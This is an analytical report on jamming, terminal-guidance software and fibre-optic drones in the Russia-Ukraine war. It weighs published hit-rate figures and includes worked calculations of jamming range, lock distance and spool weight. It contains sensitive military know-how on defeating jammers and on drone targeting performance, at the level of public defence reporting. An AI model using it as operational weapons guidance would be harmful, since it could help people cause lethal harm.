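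Interception makes the figures for guided rockets even harder to interpret. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* gives Ukrainian military data, obtained by RUSI, on the GMLRS rockets that Ukraine fires from American HIMARS launchers. Nearly 70% hit their targets in 2022, around 30% in 2023 and 2024, and often about 8% in 2025. Jamming played a large part in the decline, but Russian air defences also learned to shoot the rockets down, and Ukrainian planners had trouble getting exact target coordinates. One senior Ukrainian official told The Washington Post that jamming had made HIMARS "completely ineffective", but the newspaper also reported that Kyiv still considered the rockets effective, although jamming could push them 15 metres or more off target, which is enough to miss a pontoon bridge.

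People had chosen the targets of all these weapons before launch, so jamming gave armies a reason to improve navigation, but not to let software choose what to attack. Ukrainian officials said Britain's Storm Shadow cruise missile was less susceptible to jamming because it also compares the terrain below with a stored map, as older cruise missiles did. Russia fitted many of its glide bombs and Shahed-type drones with controlled reception pattern antennas. Such an antenna has several elements, and a processor adjusts and combines their signals so that those from the jammer's direction cancel out. An antenna with n elements can block at most n − 1 directions, so a defender can respond by placing more jammers in different spots. Iaroslav Kalinin, head of the Ukrainian electronic warfare company Infozahyst, told European Security & Defence that 70% of these weapons' capabilities depended on the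 antenna.

### How many drones jamming stopped

The most widely repeated figure for Ukraine's drone losses is RUSI's May 2023 estimate of about 10,000 a month. Some press reports attributed all of these losses to Russian countermeasures. Task & Purpose's *Ukraine is losing 10,000 drones per month*, for example, described Russia's electronic warfare systems and counter-drone weapons as "taking out" that number. Watling and Reynolds, who published the estimate for RUSI, wrote only that interference with navigation was "contributing to" the losses. They gave no breakdown by cause, and their sources for the total were three anonymous interviews, one of them with an officer of Ukraine's General Staff. James Patton Rogers, a drone expert quoted by UAS Vision, thought the number was probably too high and said most of the lost aircraft were cheap surveillance drones. The estimate is evidence that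 Ukraine was losing drones quickly, but it can't be used to work out how many losses resistance to jamming would have prevented.

In July 2024 a Ukrainian official told Reuters that the hit rate for FPV drones had fallen to between 30% and 50% in most units, mainly because of jamming, and that new pilots might manage only 10%. New and experienced pilots faced the same kinds of jammers, so the gap between them suggests that skill also mattered a great deal.

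Jajcay kept a count of what happened to the team's sorties, which separates the causes better than the other published figures:

| Outcome | Share of sorties |
|---|---|
| Hit the intended target and exploded | 43% |
| Failed because of enemy jamming | 31% |
| Failed because of unannounced Ukrainian jamming | about 3% |
| Failed because of another drone's signal | at least 3% |
| Hit the target but did not explode | about 10% |
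| Everything else (by subtraction) | about 10% |

The last row has to cover pilot error, collisions with trees and power lines, batteries that died in flight, links lost behind buildings or hills, and any drones that soldiers shot down. Jajcay gives no separate figure for gunfire.

Enemy jamming thus accounts for a little over half of the failures. Without jamming, if the affected sorties had succeeded as often as the rest, the hit rate would have risen from 43% to about 62% (43/69), but more than a third of sorties would still have failed. Software that takes over when the link fails might also save some drones that lose contact behind a hill, but it wouldn't help when a warhead fails to explode.

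The table also leaves out drones that never took off. About a quarter had a technical fault that prevented takeoff, most often in the radio receiver or video transmitter. The team also refused missions because of weather, technical problems or expected jamming. If these refusals count as failures, the success rate falls to between 20% and 30%, which implies that the team refused between 30% and 53% of its missions. Some refusals were due to expected jamming, though Jajcay doesn't say how many, so the 31% probably understates how often jamming prevented an attack. But commanders sometimes insisted on flights into areas where jammers were almost certainly active, which raised the figure. The data also come from only one team, in a sector with some of the heaviest fighting on the front.

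Russian fixed-wing reconnaissance drones faced a different threat, which better radios would not have stopped. Kalinin estimated that Ukraine destroyed at least 1,000 of them in 2024 by finding them with small radars and sending FPV drones to hit them.

### Changing the radio

The quickest way to escape a jammer was to move to a frequency it didn't cover. According to Shutyi, a Ukrainian vehicle needed one jamming module in early 2024. As Russian drones spread across more bands, it needed four or five by summer and seven by autumn. Infantry could barely carry that many modules, and a pickup's generator alone could not power them. A single jammer that splits its power across all the bands is lighter, but its signal is weaker in each. With seven bands to cover, the 10-watt jammer in the earlier example would break the link 1.1 km from the target instead of 2.4 km.

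Each new band worked only until the other side noticed it. Both armies could examine the radios in crashed drones and listen for signals. Since the parts were consumer electronics, a workshop could change a drone's hardware or software within weeks or months, and jammer makers had to keep up. According to a presentation at an electronic warfare conference in 2025, almost none of the allied electronic warfare equipment made in or before 2020 was usable in Ukraine, and only some of the equipment from 2021 and 2022 was.

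Frequency hopping is harder to defeat because the jammer has to block many channels at once. Suppose, for illustration, that a control link sends 50 short commands a second, each on a randomly chosen channel, and a jammer blocks 80% of the channels. About ten commands a second still arrive, and the chance that none arrives in a given second is 0.8⁵⁰, or roughly 1 in 70,000. A drone can fly on a fraction of its commands because each one replaces the last. To be sure of stopping it, the jammer has to block nearly all the channels, which takes more power or a position closer to the drone.

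Cost slowed the spread of this technique. Jajcay found hopping and digital transmission still rare on FPV drones in 2024 and early 2025. Most front-line FPV drones also kept analogue video, because digital video resists interference better but is more expensive and adds delay. *Eyewitness to war*, Schwennesen's report on a visit to a Ukrainian drone workshop in January 2026, compares delays of 20 and 100 milliseconds. A drone flying at 25 metres per second covers half a metre in the shorter time and 2.5 metres in the longer, which can make it hit the wall instead of a doorway.

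A directional antenna concentrates the operator's signal on the drone, with much the same effect as a more powerful transmitter. It also picks up less noise from other directions when it receives the video. But it has to keep pointing at the drone, and near the end of an attack the jammer protecting the target is in almost the same direction. The antenna then receives the jamming about as well as the drone's video, so it helps least in the last seconds.

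Ukrainian forces also attacked the jammers themselves, sometimes sending drones to destroy known systems before firing HIMARS rockets. Officials told The Washington Post that this had worked in some cases. The tactic suited a front with a few large jammers better than one where every platoon had its own. Some large systems were also hard to find. The Russian Shipovnik-Aero, for example, has a weak signature and can imitate other radio equipment. By 2025, according to Watling (2025) in *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*, electronic warfare units had largely replaced big dedicated vehicles with scattered antennas and power units whose parts they could swap quickly, so destroying one antenna no longer opened much of a gap in the jamming.

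### What jamming was still worth in 2025 and 2026

Shutyi concluded in 2025 that electronic warfare was "gradually losing the battle against frontline quadcopters". Fibre-optic drones, which Russia used heavily from the end of 2024, had no radio link to jam. New commercial quadcopters could use several radio bands, and the jammers available to the brigade were ineffective against them. Longer-range drones had also forced Ukraine's large vehicle-mounted jammers back from the front, where they had been most useful. Shutyi expected jammers to become like helmets or body armour, which may save a soldier's life but cannot guarantee survival.

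Watling, who observed several of Ukraine's more successful assault units in 2025, still considered jamming vital for troops on the move. These units jam heavily just before and during an assault, when even a short delay in the enemy's drone attacks is valuable. Because the jamming also hampers their own FPV drones, they rely more on unguided artillery then. This is broadly consistent with Shutyi's account, because an assault needs protection for a limited time, whereas a supply road needs it every day, and drone crews can keep trying different bands until one works. Most FPV drones also still used radio links that could be jammed. In May 2025 Kalinin estimated that there was about one fibre-optic FPV drone for every ten radio-controlled ones.

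Schwennesen found that by January 2026 Ukrainian control links had become remarkably resistant to jamming. They detected jamming as it happened, switched channels automatically and could use more than one receiver. Their frequency-hopping patterns were predictable enough that an enemy could in theory have imitated the signal, but Russian crews were much better at broadband noise than at systematic deception. Short-range FPV drones often carried no satellite navigation, because their makers assumed that jamming would block it. Video remained the weak point for both armies. An engineer told Schwennesen that Russian crews were trying to block the pilot's video rather than take control of the drone.

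## 2023 to 2026: terminal guidance takes over after a human picks the target

Better radios only delay the moment when a jammer near the target breaks the control link. Terminal guidance lets the drone finish an attack the pilot has already begun. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) dates Russia's first use of such software, on the Lancet-3 loitering munition, to the second half of 2023. Ukrainian forces demonstrated their own version in March 2024.

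### From the pilot's mark to impact

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers for *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025). Manufacturers said the VGI-9 was one of the most widely used guidance systems, and the study describes how a pilot uses it.

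The pilot flies to the area by hand, watching live video with an enlarged view in one corner of the screen. If jamming disrupts the connection on the way, the pilot can switch on a mode that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it leaves the jammed zone. The pilot then searches for a target, confirms it by eye and activates the lock. After that, the drone needs no further commands. If the link still works, the pilot can make small corrections, such as steering toward a tank's thinner armour.

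A module from another Ukrainian company, The Fourth Law, consists of a camera and a small computer board that fit where an FPV drone's front camera usually goes. In a demonstration for CSIS, the pilot found a moving truck in the zoomed part of the picture and flipped one switch, and a red square appeared around the truck. One algorithm then tracked the truck while another flew the drone, and a neural network kept redrawing the truck's outline. The software repeats this cycle for every frame, and at 30 frames a second, a drone flying at 25 metres per second covers less than a metre between frames.

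Confirming a target can take a pilot only seconds. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes frontline video from a Ukrainian FPV drone, which Russian forces reportedly intercepted. The signal drops out several times early on. At 56 seconds, a menu appears with a message that the drone is waiting for the pilot to confirm a target. Six seconds later, the label on the screen has changed from "Aim" to "Attacking".

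Terminal guidance is also useful when there is no jamming. It helps pilots who can't steer well enough to hit a moving vehicle. It also helps when a drone's own movement interrupts its signal. Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment and a former pilot, told Business Insider that the Hornet, an American-made loitering munition, can lose its Starlink satellite connection when it turns sharply or dives, according to a summary by the Ukrainian outlet 24 Kanal (2026). The target lock keeps the Hornet on target during the dive.

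### Following a patch of the picture or recognising an object

The simplest trackers store the patch of the image that the pilot marked and look for the most similar patch in the next frame. The target looks larger as the drone approaches, and its outline shifts as the drone descends or the vehicle turns, so the tracker has to keep updating its stored patch. If a new patch includes some of the background, the tracker may gradually start following the background instead.

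Recognition software can find a truck again after it turns or passes behind a tree, because the software recognizes trucks rather than matching one arrangement of pixels. It only works on objects that resemble its training data, and it may find the wrong truck. CSIS describes a Ukrainian kit named ZIR whose categories include tanks, artillery, infantry, minivans and civilian cars. Recognizing a minivan doesn't show whether soldiers are using it, so with terminal guidance the pilot is supposed to determine that before the lock.

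Many newer systems combine the two methods, which makes the pilot's mark less exact than it sounds. In *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, a Reuters report by Pavlov and Hunder (2025), a Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex said the guidance software had been trained on cars and motorcycles. If Mex sets a point while still 2 or 3 km from a car, the software "will already adjust to it". This is useful when the target is a speck on the screen. But if two cars are close together, the software may determine which one the drone hits, even though a human made the mark.

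### How far away a lock is possible

CSIS reports that developers extended the range of target recognition from 300 metres to an average of about 1 km in combat, and to 2 km in the best conditions. The study relied heavily on manufacturers, and other accounts give shorter distances for FPV drones. According to the Institute for the Study of War, a Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested such drones for almost two years said in May 2025 that their cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres. The Fourth Law designed its TFL-1 module to fly only the last 400 to 500 metres, according to RBC-Ukraine, citing Le Monde. WhoWhatWhy attended a company test near Kyiv where an employee suggested attacking the target, a car covered in metal nets, from 200 metres.

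Simple optics explains much of the disagreement. Suppose a camera has a 90-degree field of view and produces a picture 640 pixels wide. The picture covers a strip twice as wide as the distance to the target. At 1 km it covers 2 km, so each pixel spans about 3 metres and a 6-metre truck is about two pixels wide. The truck is about four pixels wide at 500 metres and ten at 200 metres. Enlarging part of the picture on the screen adds no detail.

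A lens with a 30-degree view would put about seven pixels on the truck at 1 km, but the pilot would have to search for it in a much narrower field of view. More pixels also help, but they require a better camera and a faster computer. A recognition range of 1 or 2 km is therefore plausible for a drone with good optics and doubtful for the cheapest FPV drones, many of which still used low-resolution analogue video.

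The background behind the target also affects lock distance. *LITAVR drone interceptors get terminal guidance system*, a report on Censor.net, gives a lock distance of up to 2 km, depending on the weather, for a drone that attacks other aircraft. An aircraft stands out against the sky more than a camouflaged truck does beside a treeline, so this figure does not apply to ground targets.

Software may also be able to track an object from farther away than a person can identify it. A pilot can lock a simple tracker onto a dark smudge on a road 2 km away, but would then be attacking something they had not identified.

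### How much more often the drones hit

According to CSIS, terminal guidance raises the success rate of strikes from around 10 to 20% to around 70 to 80%, which it describes as making success three to four times more likely. That description fits only a starting rate of about 20%; from 10%, the increase would be seven- or eightfold. The starting rate also varies considerably between pilots. In the same study, front-line operators said that most FPV missions have a 10 to 15% success rate, but that highly skilled operators reach 30 to 50%. For the skilled operators, a rise to 70 to 80% would multiply the success rate by between 1.4 and 2.7.

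The figures come from interviews, not a trial, and a "target engagement success rate" could cover every drone launched or only those that locked onto a target. Success is also loosely defined. Pilots told CSIS that current systems hit within a "reasonable impact radius", so a drone is likely to hit a tank but not necessarily where the armour is thin. Some of the additional hits will damage a vehicle without destroying it.

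In Jajcay's record of one FPV team's flights, about 37% of sorties failed because of jamming from either side or interference from other drones. If terminal guidance had turned all of these into hits, the team's hit rate would have risen from 43% to about 80%, a little less than double. A unit could triple or quadruple its hit rate only if it started much lower. Such a gain is believable for new pilots, because the software also makes up for their lack of skill. CSIS found that soldiers could learn to use the autonomous functions in half an hour to a day.

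The Fourth Law's claims about its module have varied. dev.ua's *The founder of miltech startup TheFourthLaw said the company's autonomy module increases* reports an improvement of two to three times. The company's chief executive, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, told Litnarovych of UNITED24 Media it was two to four, and Defence Connect's *The Fourth Law announces successful results* reports two to five. These are the seller's figures, and the multiples are hard to check without the starting rate.

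RBC-Ukraine also reports test data in which all of the module's first ten launches hit. This is a good result, but the sample is small. A system that hits 80% of the time would also hit ten times in a row in about one of every nine attempts (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). A test range is also more predictable than a battlefield.

### Cheap enough to buy on weak evidence

The Fourth Law told CSIS that its module costs around $50 to $100. The company estimates that the module adds 10 to 20% to the price of a drone, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian developer of AI systems for FPV drones attracts funding* (2025). The Vyriy-10, a common Ukrainian FPV drone, sells for 18,500 hryvnias (roughly $450) with the module built in, the manufacturer's chief executive says in Scroll.media's *Vyriy and The Fourth Law Launch Mass Production of Autonomous Drones*. Razomua.media's *FPV at the price of a smartphone*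 reports that a night version of another drone, with a thermal camera, costs 48,000 hryvnias on the Ukrainian state's marketplace for army units.

At these prices, uncertainty about success rates matters less to a buyer. If guidance makes each drone 20% more expensive, the cost per hit falls if the hit rate rises by more than a fifth, for example from 40% to above 48%. The module would still be worth buying even if its makers were exaggerating the benefit several times over.

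Ukraine's armed forces nevertheless began slowly. In 2024 they started buying 10,000 drones with AI functions, according to CSIS, equal to half of one percent of the about 2 million drones the country built that year. The Institute for the Study of War concluded in June 2025 that neither army had used such drones "at scale". The manufacturer who complained about the cameras also called the technology "raw" and said it had trouble following moving targets. Both armies had turned to drones controlled by optical fibre, which were simpler and already worked.

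A year later, the journalist David Axe described a very different situation in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026). He wrote that short-range FPV drones got AI guidance on a large scale in 2025 and that fixed-wing drones with ranges of up to a few hundred kilometres followed in 2026. The thirteen months between the two accounts explain some of the difference. The Vyriy-10 with built-in guidance went into mass production only in September 2025, and by November Reuters was reporting dozens of guidance systems in Ukrainian service, some of them on thousands of drones.

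The public numbers for 2026 are larger but still partial. In July, the Ukrainian manufacturer Skyfall and the Swiss-American company Auterion began delivering 50,000 Shrike FPV drones with terminal guidance, an Auterion representative told Rozouvan (2026, *Skyfall and Auterion delivering Shrike UAVs with Skynode S autonomy to Ukraine*). Germany confirmed that it had paid for 50,000 drones from Skyfall (Chiu, 2026, *Ukraine Kills Russia’s $19M Mi-28 Helicopter With $400 FPV Drone*). The Shrike order is less than 2% of the 3 million FPV drones that Ukraine's defence minister said the armed forces would receive in 2025 (UNN, 2025, *3 million FPV drones delivered to the Defense Forces in 2025*).

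Ukraine's factories could make more than 8 million FPV drones a year by 2026, according to the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine’s Defense Industry in 2025* (2026). This figure is for capacity, and actual production may be lower.

Other manufacturers also supply guidance, so the true share is higher than one order suggests. Zhluktenko told Business Insider that a significant part of modern Ukrainian drones could lock onto a target, but did not give a percentage. Fibre-optic control limits how many FPV drones need this ability. *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that fibre-optic drones made up 70% of the drones the Ukrainian National Guard used by September 2026.

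The evidence of large-scale use is better for fixed-wing drones. A defence source told Janes that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months and that most of the strikes relied on AI guidance (Rozouvan, 2026, *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*). This is a single anonymous source, and "AI guidance" may cover more than terminal guidance, since Janes lists automatic target detection among the Hornet's functions. The manufacturer declined to discuss the piloting system with journalists, according to *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* (Modern Ghana, 2026).

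Still, the success of fixed-wing drones fits the sceptical manufacturer's 2025 statement that terminal guidance already worked normally on longer-range fixed-wing aircraft and that the trouble was with quadcopters. The institute's report on Russian and Ukrainian AI drones and Axe's article therefore differ more over the aircraft than over the software.

### How a lock fails

A tracker can lose its target when smoke, trees or another vehicle hide it, or when a sudden turn takes it out of the camera's view. The pilot can take over and try again if the link still works, but if jamming has cut the link, the drone has to search for the target again, continue toward the target's last known position, or abandon the attack.

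A lock that moves to another object is worse, because the drone then attacks something nobody chose. The Institute for the Study of War describes Russian footage from January 2024 in which a Lancet-3 locked onto an armoured vehicle but swerved at the last minute and hit a pile of debris. The debris may have looked more like the stored image than the vehicle did from a new angle, but the footage alone can't establish the cause. The mistake wasted a munition, but the same fault near civilian traffic could kill people.

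An obstacle can stop a drone even when it has a perfect lock on its target. CSIS writes that guidance software can adjust for unexpected obstacles, but a cheap drone with a single small camera gets little warning of a thin branch, a power line or a net in front of a vehicle. A human pilot may recognise the net and look for a gap, while a drone that steers itself toward the middle of the target will fly into the net.

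Fog, rain, snow and darkness reduce contrast. Thermal cameras help at night because they detect heat instead of light, but CSIS notes that bad weather degrades infrared sensors too. Thermal cameras also cost more, which weakens the argument that guidance costs almost nothing.

Both armies use decoys, such as inflatable tanks and false artillery positions. CSIS reports both that AI software counters decoys that would fool the human eye and that decoys confuse recognition algorithms as well as human operators. Both claims can be true, for different decoys or at different times. Software may notice a detail that a tired pilot misses, but it needs new training images each time the enemy changes a decoy's design.

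With terminal guidance, a decoy only has to look convincing from the distance at which the pilot locks on. A simple tracker will then follow an inflatable tank just as it would a real one. A pilot who still had video might notice the flat wheels or missing shadows in the last few hundred metres and turn away, as the American crew over Serbia did when its radar target looked like a church. Locking on early protects the attack from jamming, but the pilot has to choose the target from a worse picture.

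### When contact ends before the lock

Terminal guidance works only if the pilot gets close enough to choose a target before losing the link. In the worked example from the beginning, with the operator 10 km from the target and a 10-watt jammer beside the target, the link fails when the drone is 2.4 km away. If the drone can lock on only at CSIS's average of 1 km, it has to fly the 1.4 km in between without a pilot or a target, which takes 56 seconds at 25 metres per second.

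For the general case, let D be the distance from the operator to the target and T the highest jamming ratio the link tolerates. Solving the earlier equation for the distance at which contact fails gives

x = D / (1 + √(T × P_T / P_J))

where P_T and P_J are again the operator's and the jammer's power. The pilot can lock only if the lock distance is greater than x. With D at 10 km, T at 100 and a 1-watt operator, different jammers produce these margins. The top row uses the reach that CSIS reports for portable Russian jammers in place of a calculated value.

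| Jammer at the target | Contact fails at | Lock at 2 km | Lock at 1 km | Lock at 0.5 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portable Russian jammer | 0.3 km | 1.7 km to spare | 0.7 km to spare | 0.2 km to spare |
| 10 watts split over seven bands | 1.1 km | 0.9 km to spare | 0.1 km too late | 0.6 km too late |
| 10 watts on one band | 2.4 km | 0.4 km too late | 1.4 km too late | 1.9 km too late |
| 100 watts on one band | 5 km | 3 km too late | 4 km too late | 4.5 km too late |

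CSIS puts the reach of the portable jammers at roughly 200 to 300 metres. A module that takes over for the last 500 metres is good enough against these, which may be why a company could sell one with so short a range. Russian forces also operate stronger, long-range jammers with large generators, and the same module is useless against them unless the pilot has a better link. The manufacturer quoted by the Institute for the Study of War said that Ukrainian forces struggled to bring guided quadcopters within range of a target. Euromaidan Press also notes that the automatic attack never begins if the connection fails too early.

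A defender who knows this can cut the link a little sooner, with more power or with jammers placed farther forward, instead of having to defeat the guidance software. In the model, raising the jammer's power from 10 watts to 100 adds 2.6 km to the distance at which contact fails. Extending the lock distance by the same amount would take a much better camera, clear air and an open view of the target.

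A drone that can hold its course without a link to its pilot can get past a jammer that isn't next to the target. The head of a Ukrainian drone manufacturer said in summer 2024 that Russian jammers stood along the front line more often than near the targets, which made it hard to keep contact after launch. Once past those jammers, the drone may regain its link, and the pilot can then look for a target. If the jammer protects the target itself, the link does not come back.

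Ukraine can also choose some targets before launch. In Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, trucks carried hidden drones close to Russian air bases. According to 24 Kanal, drones that lost their signal continued along programmed routes and hit the targets planners had chosen. Choosing targets in advance works for aircraft parked on a known airfield, but not for a truck that could be anywhere along 20 km of road.

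Shortening the link with relays, or protecting it from jamming with optical fibre, can also keep the operator in contact until the drone is close enough to lock onto the target. In the worked example, placing the transmitter 3 km from the target instead of 10 would maintain contact until the drone was about 0.7 km away, which leaves time for a lock at 1 km.

The remaining option is to let the drone find a target after it loses its link. This may take little more than a new rule in software that already recognises trucks. In July 2026, DroneXL (2026) described The Fourth Law's module as the start of a planned series leading to autonomous search and destroy, but stressed that a human still finds the target for the current version. Mykhailo Fedorov had announced Ukraine's efforts to build AI-powered drones in 2024 and was defence minister by June 2026. He told an interviewer that the next step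 would come "when cheap drones will search for targets and destroy them", according to dev.ua's *Fedorov*.

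## 2024 to 2026: drones steered through optical fibre

A pilot can choose a target and steer a drone to impact through an optical fibre despite jamming, so the drone doesn't need terminal guidance or onboard target selection. Armies had put fibre on missiles decades earlier, but Russia was the first to use it on large numbers of cheap FPV drones. According to Kyiv Independent's *As Russia’s fiber optic drones flood the battlefield* (2025), both armies were increasingly looking to target-recognition software to counter jamming. The software was often less reliable than a capable pilot and needed more expensive hardware on each drone, so Russian engineers tried a cable. Their drone, the Knyaz Vandal Novgorodsky ("Prince Vandal of Novgorod"), reached the front in quantity in August 2024.

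### How the fibre link works

The fibre is a strand of glass about as thick as a human hair, wound on a spool under the drone. It carries commands to the drone and video back to the operator as light. As the drone flies forward, the fibre unwinds and settles on the ground and trees behind it, so the drone doesn't have to drag the whole length. If the fibre catches on a branch, the spool releases more, according to a newspaper account quoted in *Fiber Optic Cables* (Oncea, 2025).

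A jammer's radio waves don't interfere with light inside glass, so a fibre link can last until impact no matter how powerful the jammer beside the target is. Hills and walls don't block the link either, so pilots can fly low behind trees or into a hangar. Fibre also prevents accidental jamming by friendly troops and interference between neighbouring drones. Jajcay's team had lost some of its sorties to both problems.

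Soldiers who rely on radio detectors get no warning of a fibre drone, because it doesn't broadcast video. Braszko (2025), in *Fiber Optic Drones*, a paper for the US Army's Center for Army Lessons Learned, notes that the drone's electronics still give off extremely weak signals and that a little radio energy leaks out near the operator, but both are very difficult to detect.

### Why weight limits range more than lost light

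Glass absorbs and scatters some of the light. In the best modern fibre, according to Oncea, the loss is as low as 0.16 decibels per kilometre. The share of light that remains after L kilometres is then

share = 10^(−0.016 × L)

About 16% of the light arrives after 50 km of fibre. With twice the loss per kilometre, 2.5% would still arrive. Telephone and internet companies routinely send signals through about 100 km of fibre without an amplifier, so lost light does not limit a drone's range to 20 or 30 km.

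Weight is a bigger problem. A French manufacturer's 50 km spool weighs 6.3 kg and can unwind at up to 90 km/h, according to *A French optical fiber tether spool extends drone range to 50 km* (2026). That is 126 grams per kilometre. The table shows what shorter spools would weigh at the same rate, and the flight time for each at 90 km/h, or 25 metres per second.

| Length of fibre | Light that arrives | Approximate spool weight | Time to unwind it all |
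|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 69% | 1.3 kg | 7 minutes |
| 20 km | 48% | 2.5 kg | 13 minutes |
| 30 km | 33% | 3.8 kg | 20 minutes |
| 50 km | 16% | 6.3 kg | 33 minutes |

The weights are approximate, since the French spool is also built for underwater use and a simpler casing might be lighter. Fibre carries no electric power, so the battery has to last the whole flight. An expert quoted by Forces News, a British military news service, said such drones can fly for around 20 minutes, enough to cover 30 km at this speed. Flying farther requires a larger battery, and stronger motors to lift both the battery and the spool.

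Designers can accept a smaller warhead or build a bigger drone. Fibre models typically have 10-inch propellers, while ordinary FPV drones have 7-inch ones, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. A smaller Ukrainian drone with 5-inch propellers carries one kilogram and flies 6 km on fibre, according to its maker (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukrainian drone maker is pitching its new five-inch strike FPV*). The bigger drones are slower, turn less sharply and are easier to shoot down. The Insider reported that Alexei Chadaev, whose organisation developed the Vandal, called it "heavy and unwieldy" but very accurate once a pilot gets used to it, because the picture is so good.

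Sources disagree about how often the fibre breaks. The French manufacturer advertises that circling and dodging obstacles are "not an issue". Braszko found that fast drones could lay fibre through forests without tangling, but that circling an object could snap it and that a propeller could hit the drone's own line. A long line also catches the air, which makes the drone harder to control. Taifun's *Fiber-Optic Drones*, a guide from a Ukrainian drone unit, calls snapping and snagging the biggest challenge for operators and advises particular care around trees, power lines and water. The operators' warnings deserve more weight than a sales announcement. They also fit Braszko's account if most breaks happen when a pilot turns sharply or doubles back, as pilots searching for a target often have to.

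Ranges grew quickly. In spring 2025 a Ukrainian team commander with the call sign Skhid told the Kyiv Independent that most of the team's spools held 10 km, a few held 15 km, and 20 km spools were still in testing. On 29 December 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian drones fly 50 km on fiber optic cable*, the Ukrainian company Ptashka Drones published footage of hits on a tank and other vehicles that it said were up to 50 km away. The footage shows the hits but doesn't establish the distance. An expert quoted in RUSI's *Fibre-optic drones reshaped the war in Ukraine* (2026) said that cables had reached 50 km "in some cases". The length of the spool limits how far a drone can fly, so its targets have to be closer than that if it must detour around hills or defended villages.

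Russia has also put fibre on the Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing drone. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio expert, said in September 2025 that the cable would reduce the drone's range and warhead size, according to the Institute for the Study of War. In November 2026 he reported that Russian forces had stepped up their use of fibre Molniyas, which fly about 50 metres above the ground and have a range of up to 30 km (NV, *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming*, 2026).

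### The supply road in Kursk

In August 2024 Ukrainian troops crossed the border and occupied part of Russia's Kursk region. According to Sutea's Atlantic Council article *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine* (2026), all their supplies depended on one route, from the Ukrainian city of Sumy to the Russian town of Sudzha. Russia may have tried fibre drones before. CEPA dates their first use in Ukraine to spring 2024, and other accounts mention scattered examples from 2022 or 2023, but Kursk was the first place where they mattered to a whole campaign. On 13 August a social media account posted video of a Vandal hitting a pickup truck full of Ukrainian soldiers. Chadaev claimed that Russian crews had used the drone nearly 1,000 times by September.

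The drones could wait over the route and attack vehicles whose jammers had protected them from radio-controlled drones. Dmytro, a Ukrainian medic in Sudzha, told the Kyiv Independent that "our logistics just collapsed", and compared the drive to Russian roulette with five bullets and one empty chamber. Russia's elite Rubicon drone group damaged or destroyed hundreds of trucks and other vehicles within a few weeks, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Russia built a jam-proof drone force*. Ukrainian forces withdrew in March 2025.

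Sutea reports that Ukraine lost 25% more vehicles than Russia in Kursk, an unprecedented ratio for the war, and that the losses included American Abrams tanks and Bradley fighting vehicles. Fibre drones contributed to this ratio, but so did other Russian attacks. A Ukrainian mortar commander told CEPA about constant glide bombs, large numbers of other drones and repeated infantry assaults, and North Korean troops had joined the Russian side. Ukraine's force also relied on a single supply road, which made it unusually easy to cut off. Asia Pacific Defence Reporter argues that fibre drones have too little range and explosive power to be useful outside specific missions. Blocking a road was one of those missions. The Russian crews knew which route Ukrainian vehicles had to take, and many of the vehicles hit were supply trucks and personnel carriers.

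Sutea also used strike videos published by Russian war bloggers. Between August 2024 and September 2025, a disproportionate share of the fibre-drone attacks in these videos took place in Kursk, a small part of the front. Sutea doesn't give the number of videos or Kursk's share, so readers can't judge how disproportionate it was.

The videos can show that a particular strike happened, but they are a poor basis for estimating a success rate because crews have little reason to post their misses. Fibre makes this bias stronger. A radio-controlled drone's video often dissolves into static before impact, whereas a fibre drone sends a clear picture to the end, which Braszko considers better suited to social media. Comparing one part of the front with another avoids some of this problem if crews everywhere are equally selective. But the comparison also requires the videos' locations to be right,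 and propagandists had a particular interest in Kursk. In August 2024 Russia's defence ministry published airstrike videos labelled as Kursk that The Insider traced to the Zaporizhzhia and Donetsk regions of Ukraine. Those videos showed aircraft, not fibre drones, but they are a good reason to trust only videos with independently checked locations.

### After Kursk

Rubicon and other experienced units moved to the Donetsk region in spring 2025. Soldiers from two brigades near Toretsk told the Kyiv Independent that vehicle losses had risen sharply, and one said their brigade had run out of medical evacuation vehicles within a month. UNITED24 Media's *Can Fiber-Optic Drones Be Stopped?* reports that in October a fibre drone hit a car in the centre of Kramatorsk for the first time.

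In *ON ‘FIRMS’ Ground*, Durfee looked for this change in satellite data by measuring the distance from the front line to fires that a computer model had classified as war-related. The median distance for May to September rose from 12.3 km in 2024 to 19 km in 2025. Durfee considers this consistent with the spread of fibre drones but not proof of it. Half of the 2025 fires were 19 km or more from the front, and Skhid's team was still mostly using 10 km spools that spring, so longer-range drones and missiles must have caused many of the distant fires. A decline in shelling near the front would also raise the median, even if nobody fired anything farther.

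### How many drones use fibre

Estimates of how often Russian drone crews use fibre vary by place. In October 2025 a Ukrainian platoon commander in the Kharkiv sector told UNITED24 Media that Russian crews used it on 20 to 30% of their sorties there, and that the share was above 50% for sorties against other units. Another Ukrainian brigade near Kharkiv, cited by the Institute for the Study of War, said Russia still relied mainly on radio because it lacked trained pilots.

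By August 2026, Russia was launching 10,000 FPV drones a day, and in certain key sectors 60% of them were fibre models. Euromaidan Press attributes these figures to an investigation by Tatarigami, the founder of the Ukrainian analysis group Frontelligence Insight. It also writes that most Russian FPV drones now use fibre, but the 60% figure doesn't establish this, because commanders probably send fibre drones where they are most needed. Production figures suggest a lower share for the whole front, at least in 2025. Chadaev said in September 2025 that Russia was making more than 50,000 fibre drones a month, after doubling production during the year (RBC-Ukraine's *Russia doubles fiber-optic drone production in 2025, ISW says* (2025)). That is about 1,700 a day, or a sixth of 10,000. Fibre drone output would have had to triple within a year to reach half of the total.

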